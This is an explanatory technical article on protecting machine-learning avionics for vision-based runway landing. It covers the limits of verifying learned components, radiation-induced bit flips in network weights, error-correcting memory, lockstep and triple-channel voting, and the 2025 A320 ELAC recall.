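# How hardware redundancy and model uncertainty estimates together protect avionics that use machine learning

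## Learned components in avionics and the failures their verification leaves open

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems, including its flight controls, navigation, displays and communications. For decades, engineers have written avionics software line by line from stated requirements. That method is hard to apply to some newer functions, such as recognising a runway in a camera image, because nobody can write down everything a runway may look like. Engineers instead train a model on examples, and the part of the avionics that results is called a learned component. Today it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose numerical weights an algorithm adjusts until the outputs on the training examples are close to the right answers.

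A learned component can give a wrong output because of a hardware fault or a model error. In a hardware fault, a physical defect or disturbance makes the computer store or calculate something incorrectly. Redundant hardware guards against this. In a model error, the computer runs the model as designed, but the model's output is wrong. Uncertainty estimates, which are numerical estimates of how wrong an output may be, help guard against these errors. How much protection each safeguard must provide depends on how safe the function must be and how much engineers can establish before the aircraft flies.

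### From camera image to guidance

In vision-based landing, a camera on the aircraft's nose supplies the position information that radio signals normally provide. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, describe it as a backup for when satellite navigation or the instrument landing system, a set of radio beams along the approach path, is degraded or jammed. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, give two more reasons for using it. Today's automatic landings need costly installations and reduce the number of landings an airport can handle, and a future single pilot may not manage every landing task alone.

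The function usually runs in three stages, followed by guidance. A first network draws a box around the runway in the image, and the software crops the image to that box. The crop has to be tight but contain the whole runway. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), errors in this stage carry through to everything after it. A second network then estimates the pixel coordinates of the runway's four corners.

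The third stage needs no learning. The real coordinates of the corners are in a database, so the software can search for the aircraft position and attitude from which the corners would appear where the network put them. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, write this as a least-squares problem:

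minimise over p and R: Σₖ ‖ yₖ − project(ξₖ; p, R) ‖²

Here ξₖ is the known position of corner k on the ground, yₖ is its estimated position in the image, p is the aircraft's position and R is its attitude. Four corners give eight image coordinates, which are used to solve for the six unknowns in position and attitude. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes how a Kalman filter then merges the visual position with other navigation sources, giving less weight to measurements with larger stated errors. The autopilot or the crew steers using the difference between the merged position and the intended path.

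Small pixel errors in locating a runway can cause large errors in the aircraft's estimated position. A runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres ahead spans about 13 pixels in an image 1,024 pixels across with a 60-degree field of view. If distance is judged by width alone, an error of one pixel shifts the estimate by more than 200 metres. Theau and Ducoffe measured errors of that order on 1,000 synthetic images. The median position error was 201 metres with runway corners from their network and 70 metres with the true corners, so the geometry contributes error of its own. Their network is a research model and far from a product, but the sensitivity to pixel errors is inherent in the task. Close to the ground, corners also move out of the picture or behind obstructions, and *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) notes that a solver relying on corners alone can then fail entirely.

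### How safe the function has to be

Aviation authorities grade a failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The effects and probability terms in the table come from the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The last two columns give, for each class, the figures engineers customarily use and the development assurance level, which grades the rigour of the design work.

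| Failure condition | Effect | How often it may occur | Usual target per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more crew work | Probable: one or more times in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻³, as a reference value | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | Remote: several times across a number of aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁵ | C |
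| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote: a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ | A |

A fifth level, E, covers functions whose failure has no effect on safety.

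The figure of one in a billion comes from a division. Regulators set a target of no more than one accident from system failures in ten million flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness recounts that they assumed a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. An older European guidance text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, divides the risk equally among these conditions, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The hundred is a convention that nobody derived from a count.

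The row that applies to vision-based landing depends on how the function is used. If the function stops giving a position while the crew can see the runway, that is a loss of availability, the share of time the function can be used, and it may rank as minor. A false position that nobody notices in the last seconds of an automatic landing is a loss of integrity, meaning freedom from undetected wrong output, and it could be catastrophic. A system that withholds doubtful positions gains integrity but loses availability.

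### Faults by probability, errors by process

Classical avionics engineering treats hardware faults separately from design errors. Hardware faults, such as worn components, cracked solder joints and memory bits flipped by energetic particles, occur at random, and a fleet has enough identical parts to measure their rates. Engineers can then calculate the probability of a combined failure without observing one. If a computer fails once in 100,000 hours, two computers that fail independently will both fail within the same given hour with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA treats any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure. It also requires applicants to assume that any single element will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to show that the result is not catastrophic.

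Software errors do not come from wear. The same input produces the same wrong output every time and in every copy, so duplicating the computer duplicates the error. Chance affects only which inputs the software receives. Aviation certification therefore does not require a failure rate for software errors and relies on development assurance, which the FAA defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Higher assurance levels require more evidence. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the software. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change its outcome.

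Model errors are wrong outputs of a design, so they belong under process in this scheme, but they fit poorly there. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) name two things that the process needs and training removes. The first is a complete specification, because millions of images replace the requirements nobody could write. The second is traceability from each line of code to the requirement that justifies it, because no single weight implements any requirement. Coverage tests also become less informative. Almost any image passes through almost every instruction of a neural network, so a developer can reach full statement coverage with one image and learn almost nothing about which runways the network will miss.

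A more basic problem is that development assurance treats an error as something a careful team would have avoided. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists three sources of error that remain even when everyone has worked correctly. Approximation error arises because the family of functions that a network can represent may not contain the true relation between image and corners. Estimation error arises because the training images are only a sample of all possible images, so the function that fits them best differs from the one that fits best overall. Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm may settle on a solution that is only locally good. Better work can reduce these errors but not eliminate them. A learned component therefore has a residual error rate in service, as hardware does, but this rate can't be measured across a population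 of independent parts because copies of the network all err on the same image.

### What verification covers

Verifying a learned component begins with its data. Developers first define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the component is designed to work. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) gives numerical limits for runway detection. In this ODD, the aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold, within 3 degrees of either side of the centreline, and on a path that descends at 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. The permitted roll decreases from 30 degrees in the outermost segment to 10 degrees in the last 2,500 metres. The weather is good, and the runway has the standard threshold stripes.

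The images have to cover that domain. Much of the research in this field uses the open dataset LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). For the first version, Ducoffe and colleagues rendered 14,433 training images of 32 runways from satellite imagery, tested on 2,221 more from airports absent from the training set, and added only 103 hand-labelled frames from real landings. The second version has about 110,000 images from five image sources, covering 260 airports, with ten random aircraft poses per runway in each of three distance segments. Because software places the camera, it can also compute where the runway's corners appear in the image, so labelling takes almost no effort.

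A domain written this way specifies only the conditions its writers thought to list. Fresh asphalt, low sun on wet concrete or construction work beside the threshold can all occur within the stated distances, angles and weather, and the training images may contain none of them. An image showing one of these conditions would then be an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike the training data, even though it lies inside the ODD. The selection of airports leaves another gap. Bougacha and colleagues started from the 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite pictures. This was a sound practical choice, but picture quality is unrelated to where aircraft land.

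A network also keeps producing outputs outside its operational design domain (ODD). One detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained only on runways inside the ODD still detected 4,632 of 8,178 runways in a band just beyond it. This generalisation is welcome in a benchmark, but in an aircraft it means that the output does not indicate when the design assumptions no longer hold.

The next step is to test on images not used in training, and the value of that test depends on how those images are chosen. LARD 2.0 assigns whole airports to either training or testing, so no test runway appears in training. Valentin and colleagues reached average corner errors as low as half a pixel, but they held out a random share of LARD's original training images. With about 450 images per runway, a random split almost certainly puts every runway in both sets, in which case the errors were measured on familiar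 runways seen from new angles.

Splitting the images by airport does not reveal a flaw that all of them share. A detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from every other source. If X-Plane had been the only source, the test would not have revealed this weakness. Training on all five sources gave the best average result, but all five consist of rendered images, and the original dataset contains only 103 real frames.

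In a robustness test, the tester takes an image with a known answer and searches for the alteration, among those that could happen in flight, that causes the largest error. Theau and Ducoffe rotated 100 images to imitate roll and varied their contrast, counting a position error above 1,000 metres as a failure. The result depended heavily on the search method. Within 10 degrees of added roll and a moderate range of contrast, a standard method that follows the network's gradients reached a median error of only about 500 metres, and did worse than random guessing. A method that systematically divides up the range of possible alterations passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image. A developer who had used only the first method would have overestimated the network's robustness.

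Two features of that study make its implications for safety less clear. It scores a complete failure to detect the runway as an error of 5,000 metres, which mixes missing outputs with wrong ones. Its limit of 1,000 metres is also far too loose for a landing, so passing the test proves little. More generally, a robustness test covers only the alterations its designer chose, applied to images the designer already had.

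A test checks one input, while a formal proof covers a whole set. Typically, a proof shows that for every image that differs from a given one by at most a fixed amount in each pixel, no estimated corner moves by more than a fixed distance. Such proofs need strong assumptions and scale poorly to large networks, as Valentin and colleagues point out. They also do not cover a runway for which no starting image exists. The systematic search of Theau and Ducoffe is also mathematically guaranteed to find the worst case, given enough steps. However, the guarantee assumes that two of the failures a tester would most like to rule out do not occur, namely the detector switching to a different candidate runway during the search and the corners falling into an arrangement for which the geometry cannot be solved.

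One kind of theorem does speak about unseen images. Vidot and colleagues describe generalisation bounds, which have this form:

Pr( |r − r̂| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The bound limits the gap between the error rate measured on a sample, r̂, and the true rate, r, to a margin ε that shrinks as the sample grows. It assumes that images seen in service come from the same distribution as the sample, which is in doubt when inputs may be out of distribution (OOD). Even if the assumption holds, the bound is loose. Hoeffding's inequality, the textbook version, gives a margin of about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence for a fixed network and 55,000 independent test images, about half of LARD 2.0. That margin is many orders of magnitude larger than the target rates for dangerous failures.

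### How far failure-free testing can go

A tighter statement is possible when a test produces no failures at all. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n

A perfect score on 55,000 images would at most show that the failure rate is below about 5 in 100,000 per image. In practice the evidence is weaker, because images of the same runway from the same source resemble each other and are not independent trials.

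By the same formula, a developer needs about three billion failure-free hours to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to collect them. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the network restarts the count because the new weights make it a new component. The requirement is still large if the developer counts landings instead. The FAA averages the risk of a typical flight over its duration, so the target for two-hour flights is two failures per billion landings. Supporting that target takes 1.5 billion failure-free landings under conditions that represent those of future flights.

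Engineers avoid this problem with hardware by multiplying the modest, measurable failure rates of independent parts. They can't do this with a single learned component because it has no independent parts. At a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the required testing falls to 300,000 hours, which is expensive but conceivable, so testing can be enough for a function whose failure is at worst major. If a failure could be more severe, something outside the component has to catch most of its wrong outputs in flight. These outputs fall into four groups.

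| Remaining failure | Example in vision-based landing | Why verification leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted computation | A flipped bit in a stored weight shifts a corner | Tests and proofs assume that the computer calculates correctly |
| Input outside the ODD | The aircraft flies into fog, or approaches from too steep an angle | The evidence covers only the stated conditions, and the network still gives an output |
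| OOD input inside the ODD | Construction work beside the threshold, in clear daylight | No listed condition describes it, and no training or test image contains it |
| Error on an ordinary input | The network places the far end of a clearly visible runway much too close | Training leaves residual errors, and tests cannot show that they are rare enough |

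## Hardware faults in neural-network computers and the redundant channels that catch them

An aircraft's computers sometimes calculate incorrectly because their parts age, their power supply fluctuates or particles from space strike their circuits. Engineers have dealt with such faults for decades, mainly by running a calculation more than once and comparing the results. Neural networks make this harder because they need large memories, which have more faults, and parallel processors, whose results are difficult to compare.

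### What goes wrong in the hardware

Electronic parts deteriorate, and conditions on board an aircraft speed this up. Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, list vibration, humidity, temperature cycles, power transients and electromagnetic interference as stresses that can break a part suddenly or weaken it gradually. A permanent fault lasts until someone replaces the part, while a transient fault disappears by itself, although the wrong value it leaves in memory may remain. According to several studies that Hitt and Mulcare cite, permanent faults cause only a small fraction of detected errors.

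A fault can also lie dormant. Hodson, Loveless and colleagues (2024), in *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems*, give the example of a stuck bit in unused memory, which does no harm until a program needs that memory. A dormant fault in a backup computer is especially troublesome because the crew may not discover it until the main computer has failed.

Most of the concern about memory is about particle strikes. Cosmic rays hit atoms high in the atmosphere and release showers of neutrons, which have no electric charge and pass easily through an aircraft's skin. When a neutron hits a silicon nucleus in a chip, the fragments leave a trail of charge. If enough of it collects in one memory cell, the cell changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This change, called a single-event upset, does not damage the cell, but the cell holds the wrong value until the computer writes to it again.

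The international standard for atmospheric radiation effects in avionics, IEC 62396-1, uses a flux of 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour for an aircraft at about 40,000 feet and 45 degrees latitude, counting neutrons above 10 megaelectronvolts. The usual reference value for New York at sea level is about 13. Multiplying the flux by the sensitive area of one memory cell and by the number of cells gives the expected number of upsets:

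upsets per hour = flux × sensitive area per bit × number of bits

Published upset rates for whole memories vary with the memory technology and space weather. *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's Solar-Terrestrial Centre of Excellence (STCE), repeats a University of Surrey estimate of around 60 upsets per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. The University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) reports that, according to Surrey's model, radiation at cruising altitude reached almost ten times its normal level during that peak. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests about 6 upsets per hour per gigabyte on an ordinary day, but this estimate is rough because the two figures may refer to different altitudes. With the standard's flux, it implies a sensitive area of about 10⁻¹³ square centimetres per bit, though some memory types are far less sensitive.

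At that rate, a network's 25 million unprotected weights in 32-bit format, which fill 0.1 gigabytes, would have 0.6 upsets per hour. In 8-bit format, the weights would take a quarter of the space and have a quarter of the upsets.

### A flipped bit on its way through a network

The harm from an upset depends on which bit it hits. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and the computer reads them as

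value = (−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit changes the exponent to 11111110, or 254, and the weight to 2¹²⁷. The table lists this and other flips in the same weight.

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, in effect zero |
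| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

Of the 32 bits in a floating-point weight, only the top exponent bit produces an enormous number when it flips from 0 to 1, and most of the fraction bits hardly matter. The top exponent bit is dangerous in almost any trained network because most weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, and the bit is 0 in all of those weights.

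An 8-bit integer weight is stored as a whole number from −128 to 127, with no exponent, and a scale gives the size of one step. If 127 steps represent 1.0, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 64. A single bit flip can change the stored number by at most 128 steps, which happens when the top bit flips. In this example, the number changes from 64 to −64 and the weight becomes about −0.5.

The effect of a corrupted weight depends on the calculations that follow. A network multiplies each weight by an activation, the intermediate value from the layer before, and adds up the products. If the activation is zero, the corrupted weight has no effect on this image. If the sum becomes hugely negative, the common activation function ReLU replaces it with zero, as it does any negative number, so only that part of the layer's output is lost. A hugely positive sum passes through ReLU, outweighs every other contribution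 in the next layer, and may exceed the largest number the format can hold. The computer then continues with infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another produces "not a number", which spreads to the output.

Software can easily catch absurd outputs, such as a runway corner whose coordinates lie outside the image or are not numbers. Smaller errors are harder to catch. A weight that changed from 0.5 to −0.5 may move a corner by a few pixels, which is enough to spoil the distance estimate but still leaves a runway of believable shape. The integer format therefore prevents the largest errors but not those that look plausible.

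How long the error lasts also matters. A flip in an activation corrupts the result for one image, and the Kalman filter can discount a single outlier. The next image overwrites the activation. A flip in a stored weight affects every image until the computer reloads the weight. If the weight belongs to a convolutional layer, the error also affects the whole image, because the layer applies the same few weights at every position. The position estimate may then be wrong by a similar amount in frame after frame, and a filter cannot easily separate a steady bias from a real displacement of the aircraft.

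### Evidence from fault injection and neutron beams

Researchers measure these effects in two ways. In fault injection, software flips a chosen bit while the network runs and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. In a beam test, researchers place a working chip in a stream of neutrons far denser than the natural one. Fault injection shows which bit caused an error, but it reaches only the parts of the chip that software can access. A beam hits the whole chip, including schedulers and control circuits, but researchers can't tell where a given error began. In both tests, a fault may have no effect, cause a crash, or produce a wrong result without any error signal, which is called silent data corruption.

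Hong, Frigo, Kaya and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped bits in the weights of 19 image classifiers. In most of them, flipping a single bit could lower accuracy by more than 90%. They estimated that 40 to 50% of all weights could lower accuracy by more than 10% if the worst bit flipped. They were concerned with a deliberate attacker, who would choose that bit, whereas neutrons flip bits at random. If each vulnerable weight has one such bit out of 32, about one random flip in 70 would lower accuracy by more than 10%. At the unprotected rate of 0.6 upsets per hour, this would happen about every 120 flight hours, which is too often for any failure condition above minor.

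The number format affects how much harm a fault can do. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, simulated faults in specialised chips and found that silent corruptions depended on the data type, the values, the type of layer and how often the chip reused a number. Faults could do more harm in formats able to represent far larger numbers than the network needs. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2021) limited this harm by recording the normal range of activations and clipping anything outside it during operation. This made eight networks between 3 and 50 times more resistant to faults.

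Fernandes dos Santos, Pimenta and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Increasing the Reliability of Convolutional Neural Networks on GPUs*, ran three object-detection and recognition networks on three generations of Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) in neutron beams. One was YOLO, a detector family that researchers have since applied to runways. A single fault tended to spread to several of the parallel threads into which a GPU divides its work. Switching on memory error correction sharply reduced silent corruptions but did not reduce the number of critical ones, those large enough to matter for safety. This is probably because critical errors often begin in the calculation and scheduling logic, which memory protection does not cover.

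Many field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a developer sets after manufacture, store their circuit layout in memory cells. An upset in those cells can change the circuit, and therefore the calculation, until the chip reloads its configuration. In *Selective Hardening for Neural Networks in FPGAs*, Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2019) found that some of these errors changed the network's numerical output but not its decision, and called them tolerable.

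That distinction applies better to a classifier than to a landing system. A classifier that gives "runway" a score of 0.90 instead of 0.93 still gives the right answer, but any change in a corner coordinate directly changes the aircraft's estimated position. The share of harmful faults is therefore probably higher for vision-based landing than in these studies, which also used older chips than a new aircraft would carry.

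### The A320 recall of November 2025

The most prominent recent case involved an airliner with no learned components. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command at 35,000 feet, in smooth and clear air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent index. The crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French investigation bureau BEA, adds that the nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened while control switched between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands into movements of the control surfaces. In its defect report,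 quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the airline identified ELAC number 2 as the cause.

On 28 November, after analysis of the event, the manufacturer, Airbus (2025), attributed it to intense solar radiation, which it said may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its message to airlines, which AeroInside also quotes, described a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC running software version L104. Airlines had to return to the earlier version, L103+, before the next flight. Kammel and Philip (2025) put the number of affected jets at about 6,000. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft in the United States, of which about 550 might need the change. The FAA warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

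Within a day, radiation specialists Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer questioned the solar explanation. Writing for the University of Surrey, they called the word "intense" puzzling because radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal on 30 October. The strong solar event came on 11 November, almost two weeks after the flight. *Struck by a cosmic ray* reports Dyer's alternative explanation, a particle from outside the solar system. If upsets required a solar storm, the danger would be confined to rare and partly predictable hours, but normal background radiation can cause an upset on any flight.

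Investigators have so far confirmed neither version. They examined the computers at the manufacturer, Thales. Based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus, the NTSB's account mentions a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. In May 2026, The SCSC Newsletter (2026), a publication for safety engineers, reported that Airbus had found the new software release susceptible to single-event upsets and that the NTSB investigation was still open. The latest order from the European regulator, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still describes a computer malfunction as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation.

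If Airbus is right about the cause, the case falls between the two fault categories of classical avionics engineering, random faults and design faults. The particle strike was random, but the weakness that let it affect the elevator was part of the design and shared by every computer with that software. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* speculates that version L104 added a function without protecting the data it relied on, which would explain why returning to the old version was a sufficient remedy.

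The event also shows the limits of switching to a spare. Control recovered within seconds, which was soon enough in cruise, but an aircraft landing at a normal descent rate is only about eight seconds from touchdown when it is 100 feet above the runway.

### Error-correcting memory

The first protection is to store extra bits with the data. The simplest version is a parity bit, which is set so that the number of ones in a word is even. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd, so the computer can detect the error but cannot locate it. A Hamming code uses several parity bits, each covering a different set of positions. A flipped bit causes a particular combination of parity checks to fail, which identifies its position, and the computer flips it back. For a word of 64 data bits, seven check bits are enough to locate any single error. An eighth lets the computer also detect two errors in one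 word, though not correct them, and the eight check bits together increase the memory needed by one eighth.

Since a second upset in the same word defeats the correction, the computer regularly reads through the memory and rewrites any word with an error, a process called scrubbing. The effect is easy to estimate for the 8-bit network with 25 million weights. At 6 upsets per hour per gigabyte, each 72-bit word suffers about 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ upsets per hour, and the network fills about 3.1 million such words. If λ is the rate per word and T the time between scrubs, the rate of double errors is roughly

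number of words × λ² × T / 2

Scrubbing once an hour gives about 5 × 10⁻⁹ double errors per hour, compared with about 10⁻¹² when scrubbing every second. The calculation assumes that each particle flips one bit. Some particles flip several neighbouring cells, so memory designers place the bits of one word physically apart.

Weights are also easier to check because they don't change in flight. The computer can calculate a checksum over all of them, compare it with a value recorded before departure, and reload the weights from a protected copy if the two differ. Activations change with every image, so they have no such reference value. Memory error-detection codes also can't detect a wrong product from a multiplier, because they protect whatever number the memory receives.

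### Lockstep processors and self-checking pairs

Catching a calculation error requires a second calculation. In a lockstep processor, two cores execute the same instructions on the same inputs, and a circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle. Designers often delay one core by a few cycles so that a voltage dip does not hit both at the same point in the program. A mismatch stops the processor before the wrong value spreads.

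Hodson and colleagues define a technique's coverage as the fraction of faults it detects or masks. Lockstep has high coverage for errors inside a core but very low coverage for errors in anything the cores share. If both cores read the same corrupted weight, they make the same wrong calculation and their outputs match. Lockstep therefore also needs error-correcting memory. GPUs and neural-network accelerators contain thousands of arithmetic units, and duplicating all of them for a cycle-by-cycle comparison would take up half the chip.

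A self-checking pair consists of two computers, one that commands and one that monitors. Both calculate the output, and the pair disconnects itself if they disagree. *Developing an FPGA based Redundancy Framework for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Nöldeke, 2024) includes the pair among the standard patterns for flight computers. This design improves integrity but reduces availability. If each computer fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the pair shuts down at about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, because either failure is enough. A wrong output gets through only if both computers fail in the same hour and in the same way, which has a probability below 10⁻⁸ in any given hour if the failures are independent.

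Hitt and Mulcare report that automatic landing in poor weather typically has to keep working after any single failure, and that electronic primary flight controls have to keep working after two. A second pair of computers, on standby to take over if the first shuts down, meets the landing requirement. The aircraft then carries four computers and loses the function only if both pairs shut down, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ in an hour.

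### Three channels and a vote

Three channels can achieve a similar result with one fewer computer. A voter compares their outputs and passes on the value that at least two produce. For numbers such as runway coordinates, the voter usually selects the middle value. If the channels put the runway threshold at 3,004, 3,010 and 4,800 metres, the voter passes on 3,010, and the faulty channel has almost no influence. The output continues without interruption because the voter does not have to detect the fault first.

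Let r be the probability that a channel works throughout the period in question. All three work with probability r³, and exactly two work with probability 3r²(1 − r). The system works in both cases, so its reliability is

R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

If each channel fails with probability q = 1 − r, the vote fails with probability 3q² − 2q³. For q = 10⁻⁴ in one hour, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, less than 1/3,000 of the probability for a single channel. This figure includes cases in which two channels fail differently and the voter receives three conflicting values. These cases reduce availability but do not produce an undetected wrong output, which requires two failed channels that roughly agree.

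The advantage of three channels over one shrinks with time. Over ten hours without repair, q rises to about 10⁻³ and the failure probability of the vote to 3 × 10⁻⁶. Over a three-minute approach, the vote's failure probability is only about 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹, provided a check by the computers just beforehand shows that all three channels work. If r falls below one half, three channels are worse than one.

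The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the channels fail independently. If 1% of channel failures have a cause that disables all three channels at once, these shared failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, over 30 times the rate from independent failures. The next table shows how strongly the total failure rate depends on that percentage.

| Share of channel failures with a common cause | Independent failures defeat the vote, per hour | Common-cause failures, per hour | Total, per hour |
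|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

Adding more channels doesn't prevent common-cause failures, because the same cause can disable the added channels too. Keeping such failures below 10⁻⁹ per hour with these channels would require that fewer than one in 100,000 channel failures have a common cause. No test of practical length can measure a share that small, so engineers have to argue from the design that the system achieves it. Hitt and Mulcare concluded in 2001 that common-cause failures had replaced physical hardware faults as the main threat to safety-critical systems.

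Common-cause failures can result from temporary disturbances such as lightning and strong radio fields, lasting conditions such as heat, dust and salt water, and design faults. Vision-based landing adds another possible cause, the camera, which may feed the same corrupted image to all three channels. Separate power supplies, separate locations and shielding protect against many of the physical causes. To guard against design faults, designers can use different types of processors, which are unlikely to contain the same flaw. The neural network remains a common cause as long as every channel runs an identical copy, because the copies make the same model errors and voting cannot detect them.

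Solar storms create a milder dependence between the channels, because they raise the upset rate in all of them at once without disabling them together. If upsets caused nearly all channel failures, a tenfold increase in the upset rate would raise q from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, and the failure probability of the vote would rise a hundredfold. A calculation that uses the average upset rate for the year would miss this temporary increase. Ryden and Dyer describe a storm in 1956 that was 100 times as intense as that of November 2025, and consider present avionics standards inadequate for such events. The University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* warns that upsets can accumulate and disrupt critical systems.

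Comparison logic can itself fail. Specialists at the University of Surrey compared the JetBlue event to one in 2008, when a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down off Western Australia. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of the three units that measure air data and attitude had sent false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight control computers had an algorithm to reject such spikes, but it failed when they came at a particular interval, so the aircraft dived even though the other two units were healthy. Investigators considered a particle strike as a possible trigger but could not confirm it.

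Even a well-designed voter has trouble with a Byzantine fault, in which a channel sends different values to different recipients. This can happen if a weak signal lies between the levels for 0 and 1, and one receiver reads it as 0 and another as 1. Tolerating one such fault generally takes four participants that exchange and compare what they received, unless signatures prevent a message from changing on the way.

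### Why healthy channels disagree

Hitt and Mulcare describe two ways to define agreement between redundant channels. The outputs must either be identical in every bit or lie within a threshold of each other. The first is far simpler, since any difference proves a fault, and conventional flight software can produce identical outputs by running the same instructions on the same inputs.

Parallel processors make it difficult to compare the outputs of redundant channels bit for bit, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In 32-bit format, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing, and subtracting 100 million afterwards gives 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. A GPU divides the long sums in a neural network among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines the partial sums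 can vary from one run to the next. The order will almost certainly vary between processors of different types, which designers might have chosen to avoid common-cause failures.

Rounding differences between channels usually affect only the last digits, but the network may magnify them. A runway detector produces many candidate boxes and keeps the one with the highest score. If two candidates are almost tied, a rounding difference can make two channels choose different boxes even though both are working correctly. Channels disagree more if they use separate cameras, or different frames from the same camera. At an approach speed of 70 metres per second, an aircraft moves 7 metres between frames taken a tenth of a second apart.

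The threshold has to allow for all these differences between channels. If it is too narrow, healthy channels disconnect each other and reduce availability, but if it is too wide, real faults go undetected. At 3 kilometres, a tolerance of even one pixel could hide a distance error of 200 metres. Comparing calculated positions instead of pixels lets engineers set the limit in metres, based on how much error is acceptable for landing.

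Integer arithmetic removes most of the difficulty because integer sums are the same in any order, provided they don't overflow. 8-bit networks on different chips can therefore agree bit for bit if developers also use the same rounding between layers. Developers can get a similar guarantee in floating point by prescribing the order of every sum, though this is somewhat slower.

### Weight, power and timing

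Three channels need three processors, with separate power supplies, wiring and cooling. If one accelerator draws 30 watts, three draw 90, and the voter and extra cooling add to that. The added power and weight are a modest burden in an airliner but a serious one in a small drone or air taxi, where each kilogram of equipment displaces payload or battery. Nöldeke notes that redundancy management also adds processing overhead, increases development effort and makes validation harder. He proposes moving the comparison and voting into an FPGA to relieve the main processor. The voter must also wait for the slowest channel, so the delay that matters for guidance is the longest that any channel can take, not the average.

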